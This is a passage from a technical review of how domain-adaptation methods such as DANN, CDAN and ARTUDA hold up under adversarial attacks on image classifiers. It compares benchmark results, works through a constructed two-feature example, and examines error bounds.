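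Zhang, Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks*, concluded more firmly from Office-31 that adversarial alignment is less robust than directly reducing a distance between the domains. They compared DANN and CDAN with the deep adaptation network (DAN), which reduces MMD in several layers. At ε = 0.05, average accuracy fell from 81.88% to 41.17% for DAN, from 84.07% to 34.83% for DANN and from 87.67% to 39.06% for CDAN.

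The results on individual tasks do not support such a general claim. DAN was more robust than DANN on the four tasks whose targets were pictures from a webcam or a better camera, but DANN was more robust on the two tasks whose targets were Amazon product pictures. From webcam to Amazon, DANN kept 40.43% and DAN only 19.38%.

The attack was also weak. It used the model's own predictions instead of the true labels, so on an image the model already misclassified, it pushed the prediction away from a wrong class and could correct it. At ε = 0.01, slightly more than 2.5/255, the models' accuracy fell by roughly 10% or less on benchmarks that included Office-Home and VisDA. Wang and colleagues found that models failed almost completely on both at a smaller ε.

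A second sign that the untargeted attack is weak is that the targeted version, which tries to make the model choose the class it considered least likely, did more damage. It lowered DANN's accuracy to 27.99%, compared with 34.83% for the untargeted version. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever the model's answer is wrong, so a good one should lower accuracy at least as much as any targeted attack.

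Perturbations also transferred between models. Images that Zhang, Zhou and Zhang perturbed against CDAN lowered DANN's accuracy to 35.17%, almost the same as an attack on DANN itself. Images perturbed against DAN were less effective, leaving DANN at 38.80%. Models with similar alignment methods may therefore share weaknesses, and an attacker might not need the target model's exact weights. However, a stronger direct attack could have lowered DANN's accuracy further, so these results are weak evidence of how much effectiveness perturbations lose in transfer.

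Huang and colleagues also compared CDAN with minimum class confusion (MCC), which has no discriminator and trains the label head to confuse classes less often on target images. On Office-31, MCC's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 34.2%, and CDAN's fell from 88.2% to 34.7%. On Office-Home, MCC kept 35.5% and CDAN kept 34.5%. CDAN did better on VisDA, with 48.6% against MCC's 42.5%. The most fragile method they tested on Office-31 was UPA, which relies on pseudo-labels and fell from 88.4% to 14.3%.

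The average drop in accuracy on VisDA hides large differences between classes. CDAN's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 13.0% on aeroplanes, but only from 96.3% to 92.1% on knives. MCC and MDD also stayed above 80% on knives, so the small drop there probably comes from the images or the attack rather than from CDAN's discriminator. The classifiers may tend to label perturbed images of other objects as knives, in which case actual knives would still be classified correctly.

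### Models without any alignment

A network trained only on source images is a more basic control because it has had no alignment. Awais and colleagues included one in their tests with 20-step PGD. On VisDA, the source-only network scored 43.05% on clean photographs and 0% under attack. DANN raised clean accuracy to 71.34% but also scored 0% under attack. On Office-31 and Office-Home, neither model scored above 0.06% under attack.

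The same happened with a domain generalisation method, which is trained without any data from the target domain. Awais and colleagues trained it on three PACS styles at a time and tested it on the fourth. Average accuracy was 82.92% on clean images and 0.64% under attack.

Ordinary training is therefore enough to produce the fragility. Huang and colleagues also regard it as the familiar weakness of deep networks. But scores of 0% cannot show whether alignment reduces or worsens the weakness, because the source-only model's score could not fall any further.

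One comparison shows robust accuracy above zero for a source-only model, but it is hard to trust. On DomainNet's task from photographs to sketches, Huang and colleagues report 20.0% clean and 13.1% robust accuracy for the source-only model, against 43.7% and 27.0% for CDAN. The source-only figures may come from a different attack. On the task from paintings to clip art, the source-only model scores higher under attack (20.1%) than without it (18.0%).

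Awais and colleagues ran a better test. They started with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained it further on each adaptation task using only clean images. Because the starting model already had some robustness, further training could raise or lower it. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and, in brackets, robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. JAN is a relative of DAN that applies MMD to several layers jointly.

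| Method | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 25.7 / 6.6 (26%) | 69.5 / 41.1 (59%) | 53.9 / 31.5 (58%) |
| DANN | 65.8 / 38.2 (58%) | 77.3 / 62.4 (81%) | 58.1 / 37.3 (64%) |
| CDAN | 68.0 / 41.7 (61%) | 79.7 / 65.5 (82%) | 63.0 / 43.8 (69%) |
| MDD | 67.7 / 39.5 (58%) | 80.7 / 67.5 (84%) | 63.3 / 43.4 (69%) |
| DAN | 42.2 / 22.1 (52%) | 73.7 / 42.3 (57%) | 55.2 / 24.2 (44%) |
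| JAN | 55.1 / 32.2 (58%) | 75.1 / 60.2 (80%) | 60.7 / 33.1 (54%) |

The two methods with a domain discriminator, DANN and CDAN, increased robust accuracy on all three benchmarks. Part of this gain comes from higher clean accuracy, since an image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly without the attack. But the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack also rose, so alignment did more than raise clean accuracy.

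DAN helped on VisDA, made little difference on Office-31 and reduced robust accuracy on Office-Home by seven points. Like DAN, JAN uses no discriminator, but it nearly matched DANN on Office-31, so a discriminator is not necessary for the improvement. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Awais and colleagues tried backbones with different amounts of adversarial training and reported the best results, so the rows may not all start from the same network.

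These results suggest that a discriminator does not inevitably destroy robustness. They do not show that it protects a model, since the same DANN objective gave almost no robustness when training started from an ordinary initialization.

### Whole distributions and single inputs

The reason lies in what the discriminator can measure. It compares the features of the source images as a group with those of the target images as a group. Call the extractor g. Perfect alignment means that, for every set A of feature values,

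P_S[g(x) ∈ A] = P_T[g(x) ∈ A].

Domain-adversarial training encourages distribution-level invariance, meaning that each feature value occurs about equally often in the two domains. This does not constrain how one image's features change when someone alters the image slightly.

A classifier is robust around an image x if it satisfies pointwise invariance, meaning that the features g(x′) stay close to g(x) for every x′ within ε of x, and the label head gives the same answer throughout that small region of features. This condition applies to each image separately and covers altered images that neither domain would produce.

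DANN computes its losses on unmodified images only. If two extractors give the same features for those images but respond differently to small perturbations of them, their domain and classification losses are the same, so DANN's objective does not favour the more stable one. The network's structure and starting weights may favour one of them, which would fit the large effect of the adversarially trained backbone.

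Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, measure instability around an input with the local Lipschitz constant. For a score function f, it is the largest value of

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₁ / ‖x′ − x‖

over all x′ within ε of x. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the scores. A constant of 50 means that some nearby perturbation changes the scores by 50 times its own size. Two domains can have identical feature distributions whether this constant is 1 or 50.

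Yang and colleagues also adapt the disagreement between classifiers that appears in the Ben-David bound. The ordinary version compares the answers of h′ and h on the same input. Their robust disparity compares the answer of h′ on the original input with that of h on the worst nearby input:

E over x of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{h′(x) ≠ h(x′)} ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The difference is easiest to see when h′ and h are the same classifier. A classifier never disagrees with itself on one input, so the ordinary version is 0. The robust version is the share of inputs whose predicted class an attacker can change.

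Zhang, Chao and Yan explain the fragility differently, arguing that alignment always leaves a slight gap between the domains and that attacks exploit it. As evidence, they present t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional features as points on a plane, arranged to keep neighbours together where possible. In an undefended ADDA model, perturbed target images of the digit 4 landed among other digits. In a version that also had adversarial training on the source, most perturbed target images lay away from the source clusters.

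The pictures show where perturbed features move, but they cannot establish that a remaining gap between the clean domains causes the movement. The source-only and domain generalisation results already suggest that networks are fragile for more general reasons. A small example in which the clean domains match exactly can show whether the gap is necessary for this fragility.

### A constructed example with two features

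In this constructed example, each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. The label y is 1 or −1, equally often in both domains.

| Domain | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Source | y | 0.02y |
| Target | y + 3 | 0.02y |

The first number separates the classes widely but shifts by 3 between the domains. The second does not shift, but its two values, −0.02 and 0.02, are very close together.

A linear classifier that starts with zero weights and learns from the source alone gives x₁ 50 times the weight of x₂, because every gradient update is proportional to (1, 0.02). It labels the source perfectly, and no perturbation of size 0.03 changes its predictions. In the target, however, x₁ is always positive (2 or 4), so the classifier always predicts 1. Its clean and robust accuracies on the target are both 50%.

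Now add a discriminator and let the extractor be any linear function g = ax₁ + bx₂. The features are

- source: (a + 0.02b)y
- target: (a + 0.02b)y + 3a.

The two sets of values coincide only if 3a = 0. A linear extractor must therefore drop x₁ to align the domains perfectly. With b = 50, this leaves g = 50x₂, which equals y in both domains. The discriminator can do no better than chance, and a label head that predicts the sign of g is right on every example. Alignment raises clean target accuracy from 50% to 100%.

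An attacker with ε = 0.03 subtracts 0.03 from x₂ when y = 1 and adds 0.03 when y = −1. Multiplying by 50 turns this into a change of 1.5 in the feature:

- for y = 1, g falls from 1 to −0.5
- for y = −1, g rises from −1 to 0.5.

Every prediction flips, so alignment lowers robust target accuracy from 50% to 0%. The same attack works on the source, where the original classifier was completely robust. The clean feature distributions are identical, so the attack does not depend on any gap remaining between the domains after alignment.

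Rescaling the feature by a positive factor b would not help. Clean features would lie 0.02b from the decision boundary and the attacker could move them by 0.03b, so any perturbation larger than 0.02 would still be enough to cross it.

A more complicated label head could not solve the problem either. The attacker can move the feature of any example with y = 1 to any value between −0.5 and 2.5, and the feature of any example with y = −1 to any value between −2.5 and 0.5. These ranges overlap between −0.5 and 0.5. Whatever label the head gives a value in the overlap is wrong for one class, and the attacker can move every example of that class to that value. Therefore, no label head that uses only g can have a robust accuracy above 50%.

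### Worst-case domain divergence

The attack in the example also undoes the alignment. Source features are still −1 and 1, but the perturbed target features are −0.5 and 0.5. A new discriminator that thresholds |g| at 0.75 can separate the domains without error, with target features below the threshold and source features above it. The divergence estimate therefore rises from 0 to its maximum of 2.

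Worst-case domain divergence is the largest divergence from the source that an attacker can produce by perturbing target inputs within the allowed bound:

sup over ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i of d(X_S, X̃_T).

Here X_S is the set of source inputs, and X̃_T is the set of target inputs with each xᵢ replaced by x̃ᵢ. Wang and colleagues use this quantity, together with an ideal joint loss for perturbed inputs, to bound the target error under attack. In the example, ordinary divergence is 0 and worst-case divergence is 2. DANN reduces an estimate of ordinary divergence computed on clean data, which does not show how large the worst-case divergence is.

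The ideal joint loss changes too. Before the attack, a threshold at 0 separates the classes in both domains, so the loss is 0. Afterwards, the four feature values have these labels:

| Feature value | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Source | Perturbed target | Perturbed target | Source |
| Label | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

No single threshold on g can bring the sum of the source and perturbed-target error rates below 0.5. A threshold between −1 and −0.5 classifies every source example correctly but predicts 1 for the whole perturbed target, which is wrong for half of it. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 predicts −1 for the whole perturbed target and is also wrong on half, while a threshold at 0 is wrong on all of it. Placing the threshold elsewhere or swapping the predicted labels does no better.

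An attack can succeed without leaving a large divergence between source and target features. Suppose ε = 0.04 and the attacker shifts x₂ by the full amount. The features then move by 2, so 1 becomes −1 and −1 becomes 1. The perturbed target has exactly the same feature distribution as the source, so even the best discriminator is back at chance, but every prediction is wrong. The damage now appears entirely in the ideal joint loss, which is 1, as in the crosswise example of Zhao and colleagues. Checking whether perturbed images look like source images would not detect this attack.

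### When alignment and robustness agree

Whether alignment conflicts with robustness depends on which feature shifts between the domains. Suppose the two numbers exchange roles, so that x₁ = y in both domains while x₂ is 0.02y in the source and 0.02y + 3 in the target. The features ax₁ + bx₂ then differ by 3b between the domains, so perfect alignment requires b = 0. This removes the fragile feature because it shifts, which is also why alignment removed the stable feature in the previous case. The extractor keeps x₁, and with a = 1 a perturbation of 0.03 moves the features only from ±1 to ±0.97.

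The results of Awais and colleagues fit this possibility. An adversarially trained network probably makes more stable features available to the extractor, and discriminator-based alignment can then keep or strengthen them. This is an interpretation, because their experiment does not identify which features the networks used.

A more flexible, nonlinear extractor can avoid the conflict even in the original example, where x₁ is −1 or 1 in the source and 2 or 4 in the target. It can map inputs near x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 2 to the feature −1, and inputs near x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 4 to the feature 1, changing its output at 0, 1.5 and 3. The domains are then perfectly aligned, and all labels are correct. The closest values to a change point are 1 and 2, each 0.5 away from 1.5. No perturbation smaller than 0.5 alters any feature, so at ε = 0.03 robust accuracy is 100% and worst-case divergence is 0.

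So a single classifier can have aligned features, full accuracy and robustness on these data. The linear extractor failed because it could not undo the shift in x₁, not because alignment always favours fragile features. Deep networks are nonlinear and may be able to learn a mapping that undoes the shift, but training may not find it.

A flexible extractor could also match the classes crosswise again, giving the feature −1 to inputs near x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 4, and the feature 1 to inputs near x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2. This matching needs only two change points, at 0 and 3, and every input's x₁ value is at least 1 away from both, so the wrong matching is twice as stable as the right one. Without target labels or some reason to trust x₂, a learner that selected for stability would choose the wrong matching, which has a target accuracy of 0%.

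## Why adding adversarial training to alignment often fails

DANN trains only on clean images, so one remedy is to train it on perturbed images as well, combining alignment and adversarial training in one network and one training run. This makes the classifier more robust, but it usually lowers clean accuracy on the target, often by ten points or more. The combination is difficult because target images have no labels, robustness learned on source images transfers poorly, and a single network has to be trained for both alignment and robustness.

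Lo and Patel examined these obstacles in 2022 by changing one part of the training at a time. They used DANN with a ResNet-50 on VisDA's task of adapting from renderings to photographs, and FGSM with ε = 3 in both training and testing. FGSM is a weak attack, so the robust accuracies are useful for ranking the variants but are weak evidence of how they would perform against stronger attacks.

### Missing target labels

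Adversarial training uses labels both in the attack and in the training step. In the attack, the model's own prediction is a good substitute for the true label, because pushing an image away from an unstable prediction exposes the instability whether or not the prediction is correct. Huang and colleagues trained their defence, disentangled distillation, on Office-Home with perturbations computed either from pseudo-labels or from the true target labels. Clean accuracy was 66.6% with pseudo-labels and 66.9% with true labels, and robust accuracy was 66.6% and 66.8%.

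A wrong pseudo-label does more harm in the training step, because the network is trained to predict it. Lo and Patel used an ordinary DANN to label the photographs, then trained a second DANN on perturbed photographs with those labels. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 21.2% to 27.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 73.2% to 33.1%.

They blame errors in the pseudo-labels, but this can hardly be the whole explanation. If the labelling model was about as accurate as their undefended DANN, a network that copied all its labels would still score about 73%. Pseudo-labels also did less damage in *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Desale, Mishra and Sinha, 2026), which includes a baseline that trains a DANN, then uses its pseudo-labels for adversarial training. On the same VisDA task, this baseline reached 49.6% clean accuracy and 29.3% under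 20-step PGD at the much larger ε of 8/255.

### Robustness learned on the source

The simplest way to combine adversarial training with domain alignment is to perturb only the source images, since they have labels. In Lo and Patel's version, the label head learned from perturbed source renderings, and the discriminator compared them with clean target photographs. Clean accuracy on the photographs fell 10.3 points, from 73.2% to 62.9%, while accuracy under FGSM rose 5.9 points, from 21.2% to 27.1%.

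Adversarial training makes predictions stable within ε of the training images, but a photograph is never within 3/255 of a rendering, so any stability around photographs has to come from generalisation. Wang and colleagues also warn that a defence applied in one domain may not transfer well to others. Their bound on the target error under attack uses the source loss on clean images, and source adversarial training is not designed to reduce the bound's worst-case domain divergence or its ideal joint loss.

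Transfer seems easier between similar domains. Lo and Patel also trained DANN on source images perturbed by three-step PGD and tested it with the same attack. Its accuracy under attack was 21.3% on VisDA and 68.2% on Office-31's DSLR-to-webcam task, where its clean accuracy was 95.3%. But they did not measure robust accuracy on the source images, so these figures don't show how much robustness was lost between domains.

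Some of the lost clean accuracy is unrelated to adaptation. On CIFAR-10, with a single domain and every training image labeled, TRADES lost about ten points of clean accuracy as the weight on its consistency term increased. Neither Lo and Patel nor Huang and colleagues tested adversarial training without alignment, a comparison that would have shown how much of the loss comes from combining the two.

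### Consistency in place of labels

In their next variant, Lo and Patel left the source images clean and applied a label-free consistency term, much like the one in TRADES, to the target images. They treated the clean prediction as a constant when computing the gradient, so the term directly pulls only the perturbed prediction towards the clean one. The clean prediction can still change, because both images pass through the same weights.

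With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of difference, clean accuracy was 67.1% and accuracy under FGSM was 35.0%, both higher than with source adversarial training. Other measures worked much worse. Penalising squared differences between the class scores gave 51.3% and 26.0%, and penalising absolute differences gave 56.2% and 15.8%, which is less robust than no defence. One possible reason is that adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities, and so the Kullback–Leibler divergence, unchanged, while the other two measures penalise it.

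### What the discriminator should compare

Once training includes perturbed images, the discriminator can compare clean or perturbed source images with clean or perturbed target images. Lo and Patel tested several combinations:

| Training | Pairs compared (source–target) | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | clean–clean | 73.2% | 21.2% |
| Source adversarial training | perturbed–clean | 62.9% | 27.1% |
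| Target consistency | clean–perturbed | 67.1% | 35.0% |
| Target consistency | clean–clean | 67.3% | 27.5% |
| Target consistency | clean–clean, clean–perturbed | 73.0% | 39.4% |
| Both | clean–clean, perturbed–perturbed | 63.4% | 41.6% |
| Both | clean–perturbed, perturbed–clean | 62.8% | 42.3% |
| Both | all four | 61.3% | 41.6% |

The three rows for target consistency use the same classification loss and consistency term, and differ only in what the discriminator compares. When it compared only clean pairs, the network had 27.5% accuracy under FGSM and 67.3% on clean images. When it also compared clean source images with perturbed target images, accuracy rose to 39.4% under FGSM and 73.0% on clean images, the latter almost equal to the undefended model's clean accuracy.

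Lo and Patel attribute the result to the source of the consistency signal. The prediction on the clean photograph serves as a label, so it has to be good, and aligning clean photographs with labelled renderings improves it. Perturbed photographs also benefit from their own alignment with the labelled data. This explanation is plausible, but the better variant also has two alignment losses instead of one, each at full weight, so some of the gain could come from stronger alignment alone. A run with the clean–clean loss doubled would have tested this.

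Adding perturbed source images to the best consistency variant reduced clean accuracy by 9.6 to 11.7 points and improved accuracy under FGSM by only 2.2 to 2.9 points. On this task, the network could become considerably more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy if the perturbations were applied to target images instead.

### Batch normalisation

ResNets contain batch normalisation layers. During training, these layers rescale each feature using the mean and standard deviation of the mini-batch, the group of images that the network processes together. A feature value of 5 becomes 0 in a mini-batch with a mean of 5, but 2 in one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Grouping the same images differently therefore affects their features, even if the losses stay the same.

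Lo and Patel took their best consistency variant and changed only this grouping:

| Mini-batches | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Source with clean target; perturbed target alone | 73.0% | 39.4% |
| Source alone; clean with perturbed target | 68.2% | 37.0% |
| All three separate | 68.2% | 35.5% |
| All three together | 69.0% | 41.4% |

The grouping alone changed clean accuracy by up to 4.8 points and accuracy under FGSM by up to 5.9 points, as much as some of the losses in the previous table did. A comparison between two defences can therefore mislead if their code groups images differently.

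Lo and Patel's explanation is that mixing source and target images lets information about the labelled domain reach the target features through the shared mean and standard deviation, while mixing clean and perturbed images is harmful because their features have different statistics. Together, these two effects fit the high clean accuracy in the first row. However, the explanation does not predict which effect should be stronger when all the images share a mini-batch, and the network trained that way was the most robust of the four.

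### ARTUDA

The method that came out of these experiments is ARTUDA, short for "adversarially robust training for unsupervised domain adaptation". It puts all images in one mini-batch and minimises

L(f(x_S), y_S) + KL(f(x̃_T), f(x_T)) + A(x_S, x_T) + A(x_S, x̃_T).

Here x_S is a source image with label y_S, x_T is a target image, x̃_T is its perturbed copy, and f gives the class probabilities. KL is the consistency term, with f(x_T) held constant. A is the alignment loss of whichever adaptation method ARTUDA protects; for DANN, the discriminator and the extractor optimise it in opposite directions, as before. Wang and colleagues describe ARTUDA as a combination of DANN and TRADES. Unlike TRADES, it applies the labelled loss and the consistency term to different domains.

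For the final tests, Lo and Patel trained with three-step PGD instead of FGSM. The table gives clean accuracy on VisDA, followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Training | DANN | JAN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.2 / 0.0 | 64.2 / 0.0 | 75.1 / 0.0 |
| Source adversarial training | 60.5 / 13.3 | 47.7 / 5.8 | 58.2 / 11.7 |
| ARTUDA | 65.5 / 40.7 | 58.5 / 34.4 | 68.0 / 43.6 |

ARTUDA did better than source adversarial training on both measures for all three adaptation methods. Source adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when the adaptation method has no discriminator. JAN, which has none, lost 16.5 points, compared with 12.7 for DANN and 16.9 for CDAN.

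ARTUDA's advantage over other defences varied by task. When adapting from art to clip art in Office-Home, TRADES and ARTUDA had similar accuracy under three-step PGD (41.6% and 41.3%), though ARTUDA had higher clean accuracy (54.0% against 49.3%). ARTUDA also left some classes almost unprotected. On VisDA, its accuracy under three-step PGD was 75.0% for aeroplanes but 9.2% for skateboards and 7.8% for trucks.

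An experiment by Lo and Patel suggests that robustness doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. As they increased the weight of the consistency term from 0.2 to 5, accuracy under FGSM rose from 33.3% to 54.4%, while clean accuracy stayed between 66.1% and 69.0% with no trend. If the two goals were strictly opposed, clean accuracy should have fallen. The evidence would be stronger with PGD, because a network can learn to resist the single-step attack used in its training without becoming robust to better attacks.

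Later comparisons give conflicting scores for ARTUDA, and in some of them it fails outright. Desale and colleagues report results for all twelve PACS tasks at ε = 2/255. On the nine tasks where the labelled images are photographs, paintings or cartoons, ARTUDA's clean accuracy averages 84.2%, close to DANN's 85.1%. On the three tasks where they are sketches, ARTUDA averages 45.5% and DANN 70.5%. A robust classifier can still be trained from labelled sketches, since the baseline that aligns first and then trains on pseudo-labels averages 74.5% on those three tasks. Low starting accuracy cannot be the only cause of ARTUDA's failure, because DANN scored 74.2% from photographs to sketches, not much better than on the three difficult tasks, and ARTUDA scored 74.9%.

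### Results on Office-31

Huang and colleagues found larger losses of clean accuracy. They added two kinds of adversarial training to several adaptation methods. The plain version trains the label head on clean and perturbed source images, while a discriminator aligns clean target images with clean source images and perturbed target images with perturbed source images. The TRADES version also trains on clean and perturbed source images, and has a consistency term on the target. Each cell gives average clean accuracy on Office-31, followed by accuracy under iterative FGSM with ε = 0.1:

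| Method | No defence | Plain version | TRADES version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 88.2 / 34.7 | 69.9 / 59.1 | 78.8 / 63.9 |
| MCC | 89.7 / 34.2 | 67.8 / 55.9 | 76.4 / 58.9 |
| MDD | 88.9 / 36.0 | 73.5 / 57.2 | 77.2 / 62.2 |
| UPA | 88.4 / 14.3 | 86.6 / 74.9 | not reported |

In the plain version, CDAN, MCC and MDD lost 15 to 22 points of clean accuracy and gained 21 to 25 points under attack. The original MCC has no discriminator, but the plain version seems to add one, so its similar loss is weak evidence about whether a discriminator matters. UPA lost only 1.8 points of clean accuracy and gained 60.6 points under attack.

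The average for CDAN combines very different results. The plain version lowered clean accuracy by an average of 26.7 points on the four tasks with Amazon product pictures as source or target, but by about 1.5 points on the two tasks between the webcam and the better camera. Accuracy therefore fell most where the domains differ most, as one would expect if the problem is transferring labels across a domain gap.

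Gains under attack are less certain. On the transfer from the better camera to Amazon pictures, the defended CDAN scored higher on perturbed images (41.3%) than on clean ones (35.8%). This suggests a weak attack, since a good one would leave a misclassified image unchanged rather than correct the mistake. AutoAttack reduced the defended model's average from 59.1% to 25.8%, compared with 12.5% for the undefended model. On the transfer from the webcam to the better camera, where adversarial training had looked most successful, robust accuracy fell from 92.2% under iterative FGSM to 11.8% under AutoAttack, barely above the undefended model's 9.8%.

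The trade-off was even worse on VisDA, where the plain version reduced CDAN's clean accuracy from 79.0% to 62.5% and raised its accuracy under iterative FGSM only from 48.6% to 50.9%. More than a third of the drop in clean accuracy came from knives, a class the undefended model recognised well even under attack. Accuracy on clean photographs of knives fell from 96.3% to 19.6%.

### The entanglement argument

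Huang and colleagues attribute these losses to what they call entanglement between adversarial training and adaptation. Their argument starts from an inequality. Let h be the classifier, x a clean target image, x̃ its perturbed copy and y its true label. If h errs on x̃, then either it gives x and x̃ different answers, or it gives them the same answer and errs on x too. Hence

P[h(x̃) ≠ y] ≤ P[h(x̃) ≠ h(x)] + P[h(x) ≠ y].

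Adding the clean error to both sides gives

P[h(x̃) ≠ y] + P[h(x) ≠ y] ≤ P[h(x̃) ≠ h(x)] + 2 P[h(x) ≠ y].

The left side is the robust error plus the clean error. The right side is the inconsistency, the share of images on which the attack changes the prediction, plus twice the clean error. Both terms on the right depend on h(x). Because the attacker chooses x̃ to make h(x̃) differ from y, moving h(x) towards h(x̃) can move it away from y. Huang and colleagues conclude that lowering one term may raise the other, and they call this conflict "irreconcilable".

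A hundred target images show how this can happen. Suppose that the classifier is right on 80 of them and that the attack changes its answer on 50 of those 80, but on none of the others. The clean error is 20%, the robust error is 70% and the inconsistency is 50%. Training can remove the inconsistency in two ways:

- If the perturbed copies receive the answers of their originals, the clean and robust errors are both 20%.
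- If the originals receive the answers of their perturbed copies, both errors are 70%.

The consistency term is zero for both solutions, so it favours neither. The classification loss would favour the better one if target labels were available, but without them only the source labels and the alignment can favour it.

The inequality shows that the two terms can conflict, but they don't have to. Both terms are zero if the classifier labels every target image correctly and gives the same label to every point within ε of that image. The flexible extractor in the two-feature example did this at ε = 0.03. Such a classifier exists whenever images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, although a network may not learn it.

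The inequality also applies outside adaptation. It has no source domain, alignment loss or discriminator, and it holds equally for a classifier trained and used on one labelled domain. TRADES uses a very similar decomposition and works well in that setting. A rise in the right side also doesn't prove that the errors on the left rise, because the right side is only an upper bound. Unsupervised adaptation differs because nobody can measure the clean target error during training, so training can reduce one term while increasing the other by more without anyone noticing.

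The experiments also don't show that the consistency term is the cause. The TRADES version has this term and the plain version doesn't, yet the TRADES version kept more clean accuracy for CDAN, MCC and MDD. Both versions train on perturbed source images, the ingredient that hurt clean accuracy in Lo and Patel's ablation. Their best variant without those images had a consistency term and lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. UPA's small loss is another counterexample to the claim that adversarial training and alignment always conflict when combined.

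Part of the argument still holds as a warning about shared weights. A consistency term can spread wrong answers as easily as right ones, and errors may accumulate if the network keeps training on its own predictions. Huang and colleagues avoid this by freezing an adapted model and using its predictions on clean inputs to train a separate robust model.

### Smoothing the classification and domain losses

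Rangwani and colleagues studied a related conflict, in which the perturbations apply to the network's weights instead of its inputs. Their starting point was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. For a loss C and weights w, each update has three steps. SAM first computes the small change in the weights that raises the loss fastest,

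e = ρ · ∇C(w) / ‖∇C(w)‖,

where ρ sets its size. It then computes the gradient of C at w + e. Finally, it applies this gradient to the original weights w. Like adversarial training, this is a minimum over a maximum, but one change e applies to all images in the batch.

Domain-adversarial training has a classification loss and a domain loss, so SAM can smooth either of them or both. Rangwani and colleagues tried every combination with CDAN on Office-Home's task from art to clip art:

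| Smoothed loss | Clean target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54.3% |
| Classification loss | 55.7% |
| Domain loss | 51.0% |
| Both | 54.9% |

Smooth domain-adversarial training (SDAT) therefore smooths the classification loss and leaves the discriminator's objective unchanged. It raised CDAN's average accuracy over all twelve Office-Home tasks from 68.4% to 69.5% with a ResNet-50, and from 79.3% to 82.4% with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

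The discriminator suffers because smoothing diverts it from its task. Let d be its current estimate of the divergence, which it tries to raise. A short step of length η along the gradient raises d by about η‖∇d‖. SAM follows the gradient at slightly different weights, which may point in a direction at an angle α to the true one, and then the step raises d by only η‖∇d‖ cos α. The shortfall is

η‖∇d‖(1 − cos α),

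or half of the possible progress when α is 60°. Rangwani and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most η(1 − cos α)√(2L(d* − d)), where d* is the best estimate the discriminator could reach and L limits how quickly its gradient changes. The extractor keeps pushing d down, so the gap d* − d need not close as training goes on.

This upper limit allows a large shortfall without proving that one occurs. Their measurements do suggest one, though. A smoothed discriminator identified the domains less accurately. That could also mean the domains were better aligned, but target accuracy fell too, which suggests that the discriminator had become less useful for training the extractor.

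This carries over to input perturbations only to a limited extent. Weight and input perturbations are partly linked in a network's first layer. If that layer multiplies an image x by a matrix W, adding δ to the image changes the output by Wδ. Adding the matrix Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W has the same effect on that image. But an attacker chooses a new δ for every image, whereas SAM prepares the network for one weight change that all images share. A classifier's loss can therefore be flat with respect to its weights even if the classifier is easy to attack. Rangwani and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, so SDAT's effect on robustness is unknown.

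They included one method that perturbs inputs, virtual adversarial training. It adds a consistency term on source images, which compares the prediction on each image with the prediction on the nearby copy that changes it most. On four Office-Home tasks, average accuracy on the clean target was 60.1% with this term and 61.6% with SDAT. The paper gives 59.2% for the unprotected baseline, but its four task scores average 59.8%, so the consistency term improved accuracy by 0.3 points rather than the stated 0.9. Smoothing predictions over inputs therefore did no visible harm to adaptation here, though it hardly helped.

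The warning about the discriminator applies even less directly. Training the discriminator on perturbed images changes its data, but its updates still use the full gradient of its own loss, so the shortfall derived for SAM does not arise. In Lo and Patel's experiments, adding perturbed images to the discriminator's inputs improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM.

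## Perturbations that also raise domain divergence

ARTUDA perturbs target images to change the model's predictions, but doesn't use its discriminator to choose the perturbations. DART, a divergence-aware adversarial training method proposed by Wang and colleagues, perturbs each target image both to raise the classification loss and to make the image easier for the discriminator to recognise as a target image. The network then trains on the perturbed images to reverse these two effects.

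### A bound on target error under attack

The method starts from an extension of the Ben-David bound, which holds for any pair of domains. An attacker who moves every target image by up to ε in effect creates a new target domain, in which the images have changed but the labels have not. The target error under attack is the ordinary error on the worst of these domains. Applying the Ben-David bound to each of them and taking the largest value gives

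robust err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + sup over T̃ of [ ½ d_HΔH(S, T̃) + J(S, T̃) ].

Here T̃ is a perturbed target domain, and J(S, T̃) is the ideal joint loss for the source and that domain. The source images stay clean, because the argument only needs the classifier's ordinary error on them. The bound that Wang and colleagues published has the same terms but doubles the last two:

robust err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + sup over T̃ of [ d_HΔH(S, T̃) + 2J(S, T̃) ] + sampling error.

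They compute the terms on the right from training samples, with a sampling error roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of images from each domain.

The doubling comes from one step in the proof. Wang and colleagues first bound the worst divergence and the worst ideal joint loss separately, although different perturbations may produce them. They then combine the two under one supremum using sup a + sup b ≤ 2 sup (a + b), which holds when a and b are nonnegative. The direct argument above keeps the two terms together, so it avoids the doubling. It also works for samples, because the Ben-David inequality holds exactly for the images in a sample, and only the sampling error has to be added.

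With a source error of 5%, a worst-case divergence of 0.4 and an ideal joint loss of 3%, the direct version limits the robust target error to 28%. The published version limits it to only 51%, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

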